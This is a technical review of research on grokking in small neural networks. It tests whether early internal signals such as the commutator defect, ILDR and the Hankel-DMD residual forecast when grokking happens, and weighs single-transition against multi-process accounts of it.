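In the invented example below, a signal moves thousands of steps before grokking in all five seeds. We forecast when each seed will grok in two ways. The first forecast takes the step at which the seed's signal moves and adds the average number of steps between signal and grokking in the other four seeds. The second uses only the average grokking step of the other four.

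| Seed | Signal | Grokking | Lead | Forecast from signal | Forecast from average date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 7,250 | 9,750 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 10,250 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 11,500 | 10,250 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 | 12,250 | 9,750 |

Forecasts based on the signal miss the grokking step by 1,500 steps on average, while forecasts that simply use the average grokking step miss by 1,000. The step at which the signal appears has zero correlation with the step at which grokking occurs, so an earlier signal doesn't predict earlier grokking.

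Testing only whether a signal comes first does not show whether it predicts the grokking time. If either event were equally likely to come first, the signal would lead in all five of five seeds with probability 1/32. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* applies this kind of test to the commutator defect, which led in all 12 modular-arithmetic runs (p ≈ 0.0002). That order is very unlikely to be chance, but memorisation also comes first in every run, and Sivasankar's synchronisation measure usually came first but barely correlated with the grokking time.

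### How the detectors work

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo and colleagues noticed that the training loss oscillates in networks that grok, and proposed predicting grokking by measuring the oscillations in the first epochs. Their measures include the spectral energy of the loss curve and the Hjorth parameters, three statistics that describe the size, speed and irregularity of a signal's fluctuations. They wanted to save computation by stopping runs that looked unlikely to grok, so the method forecasts whether a network will grok but not when. They also found that a large learning rate increases the oscillations without necessarily producing grokking, which could make the method wrongly predict grokking.

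*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses the oscillation measure as a baseline for forecasting individual seeds. It also reports that one of its spectral signals, which needed no labels, failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

Four newer signals come with an explicit alarm rule and a measured lead.

| Signal | Data needed | Alarm rule | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | Training batches | Above 20 and above ten times its early level | 600 to 1,600 steps in modular arithmetic, 800 to 112,000 on SCAN, 200 to 65,000 on Dyck |
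| ILDR | Test examples with labels | Above 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 | 500 to 1,300 steps in eight seeds |
| Hankel-DMD residual | 100 training examples with labels | Above ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows | 142 to 2,426 steps in four runs; late in a fifth |
| Tian-based level metric | Training inputs | Above 0.075 | Medians of 79 to 154 epochs at four weight decays; 567 epochs in one slower run |

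To calculate the commutator defect, Xu draws two random batches of training data, A and B. From the current weights θ, Xu takes one gradient step on A and then one on B, and repeats this from the same weights in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. If the gradients don't change as the weights move, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect therefore suggests that the loss surface is strongly curved.

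SCAN is the task of translating short commands into actions, and Dyck is the bracket-depth task. Xu trained 13 networks on 2,048 SCAN commands and 16 on 50 bracket sequences, with up to three seeds at each learning rate. The long leads come from the lowest learning rates, but they also depend on how Xu dates grokking. In the three Dyck runs with η = 0.001, the leads are 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps if grokking requires accuracy to hold at 98%. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu dates grokking from when accuracy first crosses 95%, and the leads for the same seeds are 400, 1,200 and 800 steps.

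Golwala measures class separation in the last layer before the output, using the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR). Inputs with the same answer form a class. The ILDR is the average squared distance between class centres divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class centre. If these averages are 10 and 5, the ratio is 2. If the centres then move apart and the classes tighten, so that the averages become 20 and 2.5, the ratio rises to 8, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

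Across Golwala's eight seeds on multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR led by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). The weight norm, flagged when it fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000, lagged by an average of 450 steps (standard deviation 200). The slow gradient, the running average whose earliest flags looked like baseline noise, lagged by an average of 1,862 steps (standard deviation 3,532). Golwala also recorded the spectral entropy of the first two weight matrices but set no alarm rule for it, so the paper has no measured lead to support its claim that spectral measures give little warning.

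The order of these signals also changes with the task. In one run on permutations of five objects, all three dated signals came before grokking, the ILDR by 14,800 steps, the norm by 12,600 and the slow gradient by 12,500. So the norm doesn't always come after grokking, even under Golwala's own rule.

The Hankel-DMD residual is based on the network's confidence in the right answers. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* records the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples every two steps, and summarises the 100 values as 19 quantiles. In each 500-step window, it fits a linear rule that predicts the next few sets of quantiles from the last few. This fitting method is called dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), and "Hankel" refers to stacking consecutive measurements. The residual is the relative error when the rule reconstructs the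 whole window, so it rises when the network's outputs start to change in a way that a linear rule can't fit.

Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested a signal derived from Yuandong Tian's theory of how two-layer networks learn features. The signal is based on how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of training inputs. Before a network learns features, this similarity should be about the same for all pairs of different inputs. The level metric measures how far the similarities depart from this pattern. Most of the experiments used addition modulo 71 and a network that squares its hidden values.

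Only the ILDR uses held-out inputs, so it isn't a purely internal measure. Anyone who can compute it can also compute test accuracy and test loss. The residual's "held-out" results come from new seeds, but the signal uses training examples.

### Alarms in networks that never grok

The usual control for false alarms is a network trained without weight decay. This control is weak because any measure that responds to weight decay will separate these networks from ones that grok, whether or not it predicts grokking. A better control is a network that fails to grok when trained with the same weight decay.

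Xu reports no false positives for the commutator defect among six controls with λ = 0 on SCAN and Dyck, but that zero is the number of controls that grokked. A false positive should be a control in which the defect met the alarm rule, and Xu doesn't count those.

The modular-arithmetic experiments have better controls. Two of the six operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never reached the grokking threshold even with λ = 1. Their defects still rose to 30 to 50 times the early level, well past the tenfold rise the alarm rule requires. In the operations that grokked, the defect eventually rose at least 513-fold. A 100-fold threshold would therefore have separated these runs, but it would also have shortened the lead time. When the actual alarm went off, the two groups' curves still overlapped.

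The defect may also rise just because the gradients shrink as the network fits its training data. If both gradients halve while the curvature stays the same, the distance between the end points halves but the divisor falls to a quarter, so the defect doubles. A tenfold fall in the gradients could therefore raise the defect tenfold, enough to reach the threshold, with no change in curvature. Curvature usually shrinks too as the fit improves, which would offset some of this. Plotting the size of the gradients next to the defect would show how much of the rise comes from smaller gradients.

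Golwala's eight-seed comparison includes no network that failed to grok, so the ILDR's false-alarm rate is unknown.

The researchers did measure false alarms for the Hankel-DMD residual. On new seeds, the alarm came before grokking in four of the five networks that grokked and 226 steps after it in the fifth. It also went off in six of the 12 networks that had not grokked by step 6,000, so just over half of the alarms came from networks that hadn't grokked. On an earlier set of 16 runs, the same rule raised no alarms, although five of the networks grokked.

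The paper's more favourable figure is an AUROC of 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen network that grokked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't, which was true of 56 of the 60 pairs here. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00. The AUROC also gives no information about the alarm threshold or when a network groks.

Weight decay may explain much of this separation. The networks that grokked appear to have had λ = 1 and the others a smaller value, so the setting alone could have separated them. On a shared set of 22 runs with a different scoring method, the total weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98 and the residual had 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Some of the false alarms could come from networks that would have grokked later, since a few seeds without weight decay took more than 500,000 steps to grok, but an alarm that early would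 hardly help anyone decide how long to train.

The Tian-based level metric passed the easy control. With λ = 0.0002, it crossed the threshold of 0.075 in all 15 seeds, at a median of epoch 17, and in none of the 15 controls without weight decay. The margin was narrow, because one control reached 0.0645. Xu then trained 60 networks with different moduli and amounts of training data. The metric crossed the threshold in all 60 between about epochs 11 and 25, including every network that failed to grok. With ReLU, a more common activation that replaces negative values with zero, it crossed at epoch 0.

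The same paper describes a more specific signal, but it comes too late to predict the jump. An alarm goes off when the ratio between the second- and third-largest eigenvalues from the last 20 weight updates rises fast enough. It went off in all 15 networks that grokked and none of the 15 controls. In the networks that grokked, this happened at epoch 174, about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%. With a window of 10 updates instead of 20, the alarm went off in all three controls and only one of three networks that grokked.

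### Forecasting the date

The published dates for the commutator defect and the ILDR are detailed enough to repeat the test from the invented example. The table gives the average error size in steps. Each forecast for the defect uses only the other two runs with the same learning rate. The defect results exclude learning rates with fewer than three dated runs.

| Signal and runs | Error using the signal | Error using the average date |
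|---|---|---|
| Defect, 9 SCAN runs | 5,730 | 5,880 |
| Defect, 12 Dyck runs | 6,590 | 5,080 |
| ILDR, 8 seeds | 243 | 400 |
| ILDR, 5 later runs | 490 | 520 |

The commutator defect hardly improves forecasts of when a network will grok on SCAN, and it makes them worse on Dyck. In all three Dyck runs with η = 0.001, the defect crossed its threshold at step 200, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. With η = 0.0001, the defect crossed its threshold earliest in the network that grokked last. With only three seeds per setting, these results can't rule out a weak relation, but they don't support using the defect to forecast when a network will grok.

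Xu instead presents a power law as evidence of predictive value. On SCAN, the fitted lead is 0.149 times the grokking time raised to the power 1.18, with an R² of 0.99. But the lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the grokking time appears on both sides of the fit. The fit can therefore be excellent even if the alarm time is unrelated to the grokking time. For example, if the alarm always came at step 1,000 and three networks grokked at steps 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the same fit would give an exponent of 1.17 and an R² of 0.99.

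The formula also fails to predict when grokking will happen. An alarm at step 1,000 is consistent with grokking near either step 2,600 or step 33,000. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 139,600 steps, which would put the alarm before training began.

The ILDR does better. In Golwala's eight seeds, later alarms tended to go with later grokking, and using the alarm reduced the error from 400 to 243 steps. But the average lead used in this test came from the same eight seeds. Golwala's early-stopping experiment lists times for five more runs, apparently on the same task. For these runs, forecasting from the alarm and the eight-seed average lead gives an error of 490 steps, barely better than the 520 steps from using the eight-seed average grokking time. The five runs reuse seed numbers from the first experiment but have different grokking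 times, so they are not exact repeats.

The ILDR may also forecast well partly because its alarm comes after test accuracy has started to rise. In those five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. A rule based on test accuracy passing 10% might work just as well with much less computation. One ILDR calculation on 1,000 examples takes about as long as 25 training steps.

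Golwala's alarm rule can fail when grokking is fast. The rule needs a baseline at step 3,000. With 40% of the table used for training, the network grokked at that step, 500 steps before the ILDR alarm.

The Hankel-DMD paper doesn't give enough individual dates to repeat the calculation, but its leads vary widely. The four early alarms came between 142 and 2,426 steps before grokking. Networks with λ = 1 grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361. Adding an average lead to the alarm date would probably give a much larger error than always forecasting step 3,398.

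The level metric's lead depends on weight decay, as its dates show. The first row is a single run, and the other figures are medians over five seeds.

| λ | Alarm (epoch) | 50% test accuracy (epoch) | Lead (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 527 | 1,094 | 567 |
| 0.00005 | 185 | 312 | 127 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 174 | 154 |
| 0.0002 | 17 | 101 | 84 |
| 0.0005 | 23 | 102 | 79 |

The abstract reports a lead of 567 epochs alongside a grokking time of epoch 1,527, when test accuracy reached 99%. Measured to that epoch, the lead would be 1,000 epochs. Cutting λ fifty-fold lengthened the lead only about sevenfold, so the lead doesn't follow the simple decay clock. However, the experiments used Adam, which may apply weight decay differently from AdamW. At the three strongest weight-decay settings, the alarm came at almost the same epoch while the grokking time changed, which again makes the alarm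 a poor basis for forecasting when grokking will occur.

### Changing the signal alone

An experimenter can't change any of these measures completely on its own, because changing it means changing the weights. The best available control is an equally large weight change that leaves the measure unchanged. Mehendale and Chopra's uncapped split networks were a control of this kind.

Golwala's intervention experiment doesn't isolate the ILDR. When the alarm went off, Golwala changed the learning rate or the weight decay. Tripling weight decay brought the mean grokking time forward from step 5,567 to step 5,000, and cutting it to a tenth delayed grokking to step 16,267. Like Sivasankar's weight-decay experiment, this shows only that weight decay affects grokking time. Making the same change at a step unrelated to the alarm would at least test whether timing matters. Golwala also reports that each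 change lasted only 500 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of more than 10,000 steps.

In the Hankel-DMD paper, halving the learning rate when the residual triggered an alarm did not reliably speed up grokking, and it stopped one of ten networks from grokking. Halving it at fixed or random times, as controls, caused no failures. In a separate experiment, random changes to the weights disturbed accuracy about three times as much when the residual was high. This suggests that networks are more fragile then, but it doesn't show that the residual affects when grokking happens.

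Xu made the most direct attempt to change a signal, by pushing the weights in the direction that separates the two end points of the commutator calculation. In 27 modular arithmetic runs, neither these pushes nor random pushes of the same size changed the grokking time. If the pushes raised the commutator defect, this is good evidence that a higher defect doesn't make grokking happen earlier on this task.

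On Dyck, a single push reduced the grokking time from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, but on SCAN it prevented grokking within the training budget. Repeated noise on SCAN led to grokking at about step 8,500, compared with about 9,500 to 17,500 for the unmodified seeds. Xu describes this as 32% faster than the fastest unmodified seed, but the difference is only about 11%. The SCAN and Dyck experiments also lack the random pushes of equal size that served as a control in modular arithmetic.

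Xu also tried to suppress the defect by weakening the part of each gradient that lay outside 16 directions learned from an earlier run. With that part fully removed, none of the 12 networks trained on modular arithmetic grokked. But limiting updates to 16 random directions had the same effect, and either restriction leaves a network with about 290,000 weights very little room to learn.

Partial suppression leaves open whether the commutator defect plays any part in grokking. Weakening the part of the gradient outside the learned directions by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while weakening the part outside 16 random directions by the same amount changed the timing by less than 50 steps. But the random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this control shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW adjusts its step sizes to the size of recent gradients,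 which largely cancels the shrinking. The learned directions contain more of the gradient, so weakening the rest also changes the direction of the updates, and that alone could delay grokking.

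## Deciding between one transition and several

Some measures move before the jump in test accuracy and others after it, but we can't tell from the order alone how many changes are taking place inside the network. A single transition can explain the order as well as several can.

In the single-event account, one underlying quantity x changes during the run, and every measure depends on x alone. The measures get different dates only because the rule for dating each one is met at a different value of x. Suppose x rises from 0 to 1 as the network moves from the memorising solution to the generalising one. If a Fourier measure meets its rule at x = 0.2, test accuracy passes its threshold at x = 0.6 and effective rank meets its rule at x = 0.9, then the Fourier measure is dated before the accuracy jump and effective rank after it, even though there is only one change.

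In the several-process account, test accuracy depends on at least two quantities, each changing at its own rate. For example, a generalising circuit might grow while a memorising one shrinks, and accuracy jumps when the first outweighs the second. Nothing else has to happen at that training step.

The single-event account is more restrictive. If x only rises, changing the seed or hyperparameters cannot reverse the order of two events dated by the same rules. The value of one measure should also predict the value of another in every run. If several processes overlap, the order of events and the relation between measures can both vary across runs. Neither account requires a sudden change, because x could rise slowly.

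### The case for a single event

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) compare grokking to water vapour condensing. Condensation is a first-order phase transition, in which a system switches between two distinct states and can contain a mixture of both. They studied two-layer networks trained with added noise until the weights settled into a stable distribution, which is also the distribution a Bayesian learner would reach.

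The theory describes each hidden neuron by its overlap Φ with the pattern it should learn. For modular addition, Φ measures the strength of a Fourier wave in the neuron's weights. The probability of a given overlap is proportional to

e^(−d · S(Φ))

where d grows with the size of the problem and S is a function with one or more minima. With little data or a lot of noise, the only important minimum is at Φ = 0, where the neuron ignores the task. With more data or less noise, a minimum at a non-zero Φ becomes just as low. The factor d makes this switch abrupt. If d is 150, a difference of 0.1 between the minima makes one about three million times more probable than the other.

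This is the best theoretical case for a single event because one quantity controls several changes. When neurons move to the new minimum, their weights gain Fourier structure, the kernel gains new features, and the error falls. For modular addition, solving one equation for one unknown gives both the error and the distribution of the weights.

The group tested the theory on a simpler task, learning a cubic function, with ensembles of 200 networks. The transition became sharper as they scaled up the networks and the data. For modular addition with p = 401, they calculated that the first neurons learn a wave at a noise level of about 0.227 and that nearly all have learned one by about 0.175. The error falls by about 30% between these levels, so even the theory's single transition is spread over a range of noise levels.

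*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves an even simpler model exactly. Positive examples are numbers above a small value ε, and negative examples are numbers below −ε. The model has one adjustable parameter, a cut-off b, and classifies every number above b as positive. In the simplest case, training shrinks b exponentially towards zero. The model fits the training data once b is below the smallest positive training example, but it keeps making test errors until b falls below ε.

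The table works through an example with ε = 0.1, a starting cut-off of 2 and a smallest positive training example of 0.5.

| Time | Cut-off b | Training errors | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | Some | 43% |
| 1 | 0.74 | Some | 24% |
| 2 | 0.27 | None | 8% |
| 3 | 0.10 | None | 0% |
| 4 | 0.04 | None | 0% |

The test error reaches exactly zero just before time 3, and its curve has a kink there. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition because the error falls continuously to zero instead of jumping. But b shrinks by the same factor in every period, before and after the kink.

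As in the earlier example with steadily rising margins, a steady change inside the network can carry the last examples across the boundary at a definite time, so a sharp change in accuracy is not evidence of a sharp change there.

Internal changes can still be sudden. In a larger model that learned to predict a row of cells updated by a fixed local rule, Žunkovič and Ilievski found that spikes in the training loss coincided with sudden steps in the effective dimension of the model's internal representation. The accuracy curve alone could not have shown these steps.

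### What an equilibrium theory leaves out

Rubin and colleagues' transition happens as the amount of data, the noise or the network's width changes. All three stay fixed in an ordinary training run, so the theory describes how finished networks vary with these settings, not how one network changes during training.

The group connects training time to dataset size by noting that networks often behave similarly as either increases. That is reasonable when every step uses new examples, but in grokking the network sees the same training pairs repeatedly. The theory also replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. However, the group reports that the same feature learning appears in finite datasets where the gap is visible.

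Even if the theory correctly identifies the preferred state, it doesn't describe the route to it. Ice is the stable form of water below freezing point, but we can't predict from that alone when a supercooled drop will freeze. The hidden neurons could develop waves thousands of steps before the output layer uses them, or the two layers could change together, and both routes can end in the same equilibrium. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* makes the same distinction when it uses the learning coefficient to rank solutions and attributes the timing of the move to the optimiser.

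The transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a network with a few hundred neurons, the neurons could switch one after another, so measures that depend on the first few would move before measures that depend on most of them.

### The case for several processes

Varma and colleagues explain grokking with two circuits that develop at different speeds. Kim's theory also has two rates, a fast one for the training error and a slow one for whatever weight decay has to remove. In both accounts, there would be no plateau if everything changed at the same speed.

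Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked directly for competing groups of neurons. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity, with 40-bit strings in which three bits determined the answer. In each of five runs, they removed the neurons with the smallest weights until the predictions changed. After grokking, six or eight neurons were enough to preserve the predictions.

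Those few neurons had about the same average norm as the others until slightly before the jump, when they began to grow rapidly while the rest slowly shrank. The number of neurons needed for the predictions fell only when the test loss did. The group found the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay. The total weight norm would hide this pattern because it combines the growing neurons with the shrinking ones.

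Merrill and colleagues' results are good evidence that different parts of the network change in different ways, but weaker evidence that they change independently. They picked the important neurons from the finished network, and neurons that end up large must have grown at some point, so only the timing of their growth is informative. A single change could also make one group of neurons grow and the other shrink.

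The same paper includes a case in which generalisation came in two steps. Transformers learning modular addition scored above chance on the test pairs well before they grokked. Their accuracy matched the share of test pairs that could be answered by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set. The networks had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a before they learned to add. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy stayed near zero until grokking. The experiment used only three seeds per task, but the addition results are hard to describe as a single transition.

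Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives three stages for two-layer networks:

- In lazy learning, the output layer fits the training data using the random features the hidden layer started with.
- In independent feature learning, the gradient reaching the hidden layer carries information about the answers, and each neuron develops a feature on its own.
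- In interactive feature learning, the neurons affect one another, and the gradient shifts towards features that are still missing.

These stages could explain why some measures move early and others late. A kernel measure might change as soon as individual neurons learn features, while accuracy might stay low until the network has learned enough different features. However, the theory gives only the order of the stages, so experiments are needed to find when each measure changes.

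### Model size and the two timescales

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the speeds of memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained small two-layer transformers of many widths on half of each modular division table, for ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten seeds per setting. They defined generalisation time as the number of epochs needed to reach 99% validation accuracy. To measure memorisation time, they trained networks of the same size on random answers containing the same amount of information and recorded when training accuracy reached 99%.

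Larger networks were faster at both, but memorisation sped up much more. The table gives approximate times for p = 113, calculated from the curves that Song and Ye fitted to their results.

| Number of weights | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 |
| 400,000 | 25 | 57 |

The smaller network should generalise before it memorises, with no delay, while the larger one should memorise first and then grok. Song and Ye compared the size at which the two measured times were equal with the smallest size at which all ten seeds showed a delay. Across the ten primes, these sizes had a Spearman correlation of 0.988, although grokking began at sizes about 32% below those predicted.

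The fitted curves also predict that no model size will grok consistently above a prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. In further runs, Song and Ye found five exceptions at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none among the sizes they tried at p = 193, 197 and 199. The prediction allows for individual runs that grok, and 30 of the 190 runs at p = 199 still had a delay.

These results support a competition between the rates of memorisation and generalisation, because changing the model's size can remove the plateau without preventing generalisation. The small networks had no long memorising phase for a single event to end. But the times measured for memorisation and generalisation are not fully separate, since the networks used to measure generalisation could also be memorising their training pairs. The gap between the predicted and observed sizes also changed with the training settings,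 so the method needs to be recalibrated for each setting.

The memorisation time also depends on how researchers score training accuracy. Song and Ye scored it during each epoch, with dropout on. Scoring the same networks after each epoch, without dropout, shortened the measured memorisation time by a factor of 2 to 14. That would lower the predicted size, and it could also change the observed size, because the same scoring determines when a delay begins. The study records only when accuracy changes, so it can't show whether rank, the kernel and Fourier structure change together during the plateau.

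### Several measures on one time axis

Comparing changes within one run avoids combining timings from different networks. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* does this for a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 37 for 210,000 steps. Its main measure is a ratio, computed from the network's output scores, that shows how closely a training example is surrounded by others with the same answer, compared with all the training examples. The ratio rises when examples with the same answer gather.

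The paper marks on a shared logarithmic axis when several measures began to change. The weight norm began to fall first, and the ratio for training examples began to rise slightly later, both before validation accuracy rose. The ratio for validation examples rose with accuracy, and all the measures levelled off together as accuracy approached 100%.

The order in which the measures change is easy to see because every curve comes from the same weights, but either one transition or several could explain it. The measures could all follow one quantity, with some responding to small changes in it and others only to large ones. Alternatively, there could be separate transitions, with weight decay removing the memorising solution while another process groups the examples by answer.

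One run can't show whether the order would hold with another seed, whether the norm falls earlier in runs that grok earlier, or how the intervals depend on weight decay. The researchers also state no threshold for the onsets, and the norm's early start is weak evidence because decay alone would halve it about every 6,900 steps. They chose the ratio's scale setting by trial and error, using 10 for this network and 0.01 for a transformer. The transformer results were similar, but they measured its ratio at only 51 points over 40,000 epochs, too few to date closely spaced events.

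### Four tests

More runs could separate the two accounts in four ways.

| Test | Expected from a single event | Expected from several processes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the hyperparameters | All intervals stretch or shrink by the same factor | The ratios between intervals change |
| Compare seeds | The dates move together | The dates vary partly independently |
| Intervene during training | All later dates shift | One date shifts while another stays the same |
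| Repeat runs near the boundary of grokking | Two separate groups of networks and hysteresis, if the event is first-order | Intermediate networks are possible, and hysteresis is not required |

Hysteresis means that a system's switching point depends on the direction of change. The last test mainly checks for a first-order transition, so a negative result would not rule out a single continuous transition like the one in Žunkovič and Ilievski's model.

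### Ratios across hyperparameters

Intervals should start at the memorisation time, as with the delay law. Changing weight decay alone is a weak test, because if weight decay sets the speed of two separate processes, both will slow by the same factor and look like one event.

Truong's experiments avoid this problem by changing the norm budget. A larger budget delayed grokking but had little effect on when the embedding finished compressing. This is evidence against a single transition, but it only covers the end of the compression.

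Xu's runs with the Tian-based level metric give a similar result for an early signal. The metric crossed its threshold 48% of the way to the accuracy jump with the weakest weight decay, and between 11% and 23% of the way with the three strongest. The 48% figure comes from a single run, and all the intervals start at initialisation, so this only suggests that the early signal and the jump have different rates. The metric also crossed its threshold in networks that never grokked. A single transition could explain this only if those networks started it and then stalled.

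Nobody has yet reported event times for all five families of measures across a grid of hyperparameters, so this test can be applied to only one or two measures at a time.

### Dates across seeds

The results across seeds differ between measures. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the steepest fall in rank stayed close to the grokking time even though the grokking time varied by thousands of steps, so the two changes could easily belong to the same event. The synchronisation time that Sivasankar measured correlated only weakly with grokking time, which suggests that synchronisation and the jump are at least partly separate.

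A weak correlation can also come from imprecise dates. If one event causes both changes, but grokking times have a standard deviation of 200 steps and the error in dating the measure's change has a standard deviation of 400, the expected correlation is 0.45. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds and a shorter logging interval would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

A strong correlation wouldn't settle the question either, because a seed with a favourable start might speed up two separate processes. Plotting one measure against another throughout training would be more informative. If there is a single transition, runs with different seeds should trace the same curve, even if they move along it at different speeds. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison for Fourier structure, rank and the kernel together.

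### Interventions that separate two dates

So far, the changes most clearly separated from the jump come after it. In Truong's transformers, adding LayerNorm moved much of the fall in rank from before grokking to after it. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, increasing a constant in AdamW stopped a late fall in rank without affecting test accuracy. Some networks also lose their ability to generalise long after they grok. These later changes must have at least some causes of their own.

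It is much less clear whether the changes before the jump are separate. Adjusting weight decay or the learning rate affects the whole network, so it can't isolate one change. A better experiment would start during the plateau and repeatedly remove the Fourier waves that the network is beginning to use. A control network would lose an equal amount of weight at other frequencies. If rank and the norm still fell on schedule while test accuracy stayed flat, those changes would not depend on the Fourier circuit. If rank and the norm stopped falling too, that would support the single-event account.

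There is some evidence that removing the competition shortens the delay. Song and Ye cite work by Minegishi and colleagues (2025), who selected sparse subnetworks from grokked networks, retrained them from their original starting weights, and found that they learned with much less delay. But selecting the subnetworks required a network that had already grokked, and a shorter delay doesn't show which internal measure would have moved first.

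### Two states and hysteresis

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used methods from physics to look for a phase transition as the fraction of the addition table used for training changes. They trained transformers on modular addition with 13 prime moduli, ten training fractions and 50 seeds per setting, then added a finer set of runs that included larger primes. At the end of training, they measured how much of the variation in the network's activations lay in its five strongest directions.

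The change between weakly and strongly concentrated activations, near a training fraction of 0.4, became sharper as p increased. Differences between seeds also peaked there, and the peak grew with p. A model in which the peak grows without limit fitted the results better than one in which it levels off. This supports a real transition as the training fraction varies, although the comparison included only one form of levelling off.

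The evidence for two states is mixed. At the two largest primes, a statistic based on the spread of results across seeds turned negative, as it would in a first-order transition. But the results from the 50 seeds formed one peak instead of two, and a long tail of unusual seeds could also make the statistic negative. Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition unresolved. They measured networks at the end of training, so their results don't show when anything happens within a run.

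Varma and colleagues come closest to providing evidence of hysteresis. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached a test accuracy of around 0.7. Networks that had already grokked on the full table fell to that accuracy only when training continued on 800 to 1,000 examples. The accuracy reached with a given amount of data therefore depended on whether the network had already grokked. The group concludes that the idea of a single critical dataset size is too simple.

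The same experiments also provide evidence against a sudden switch. When networks that had already grokked continued training on less data, their final accuracy varied smoothly with the amount of data. The difference between the two starting points could also come from slow training, because a network may need far more than the 100,000 further steps it received to settle.

A full test would lower and then raise the training fraction through a series of values for the same networks, recording the internal measures at each one, and then repeat the series with ten times as many training steps at each fraction. If the gap between the downward and upward curves shrank towards zero, slow training would be enough to explain it. If the gap remained and individual networks stayed in one of two distinct states, the case for a first-order transition would be much stronger. Rank, the kernel and Fourier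 structure should then switch at the same fraction, but finding out which changes first would still require closely spaced measurements during the switch.
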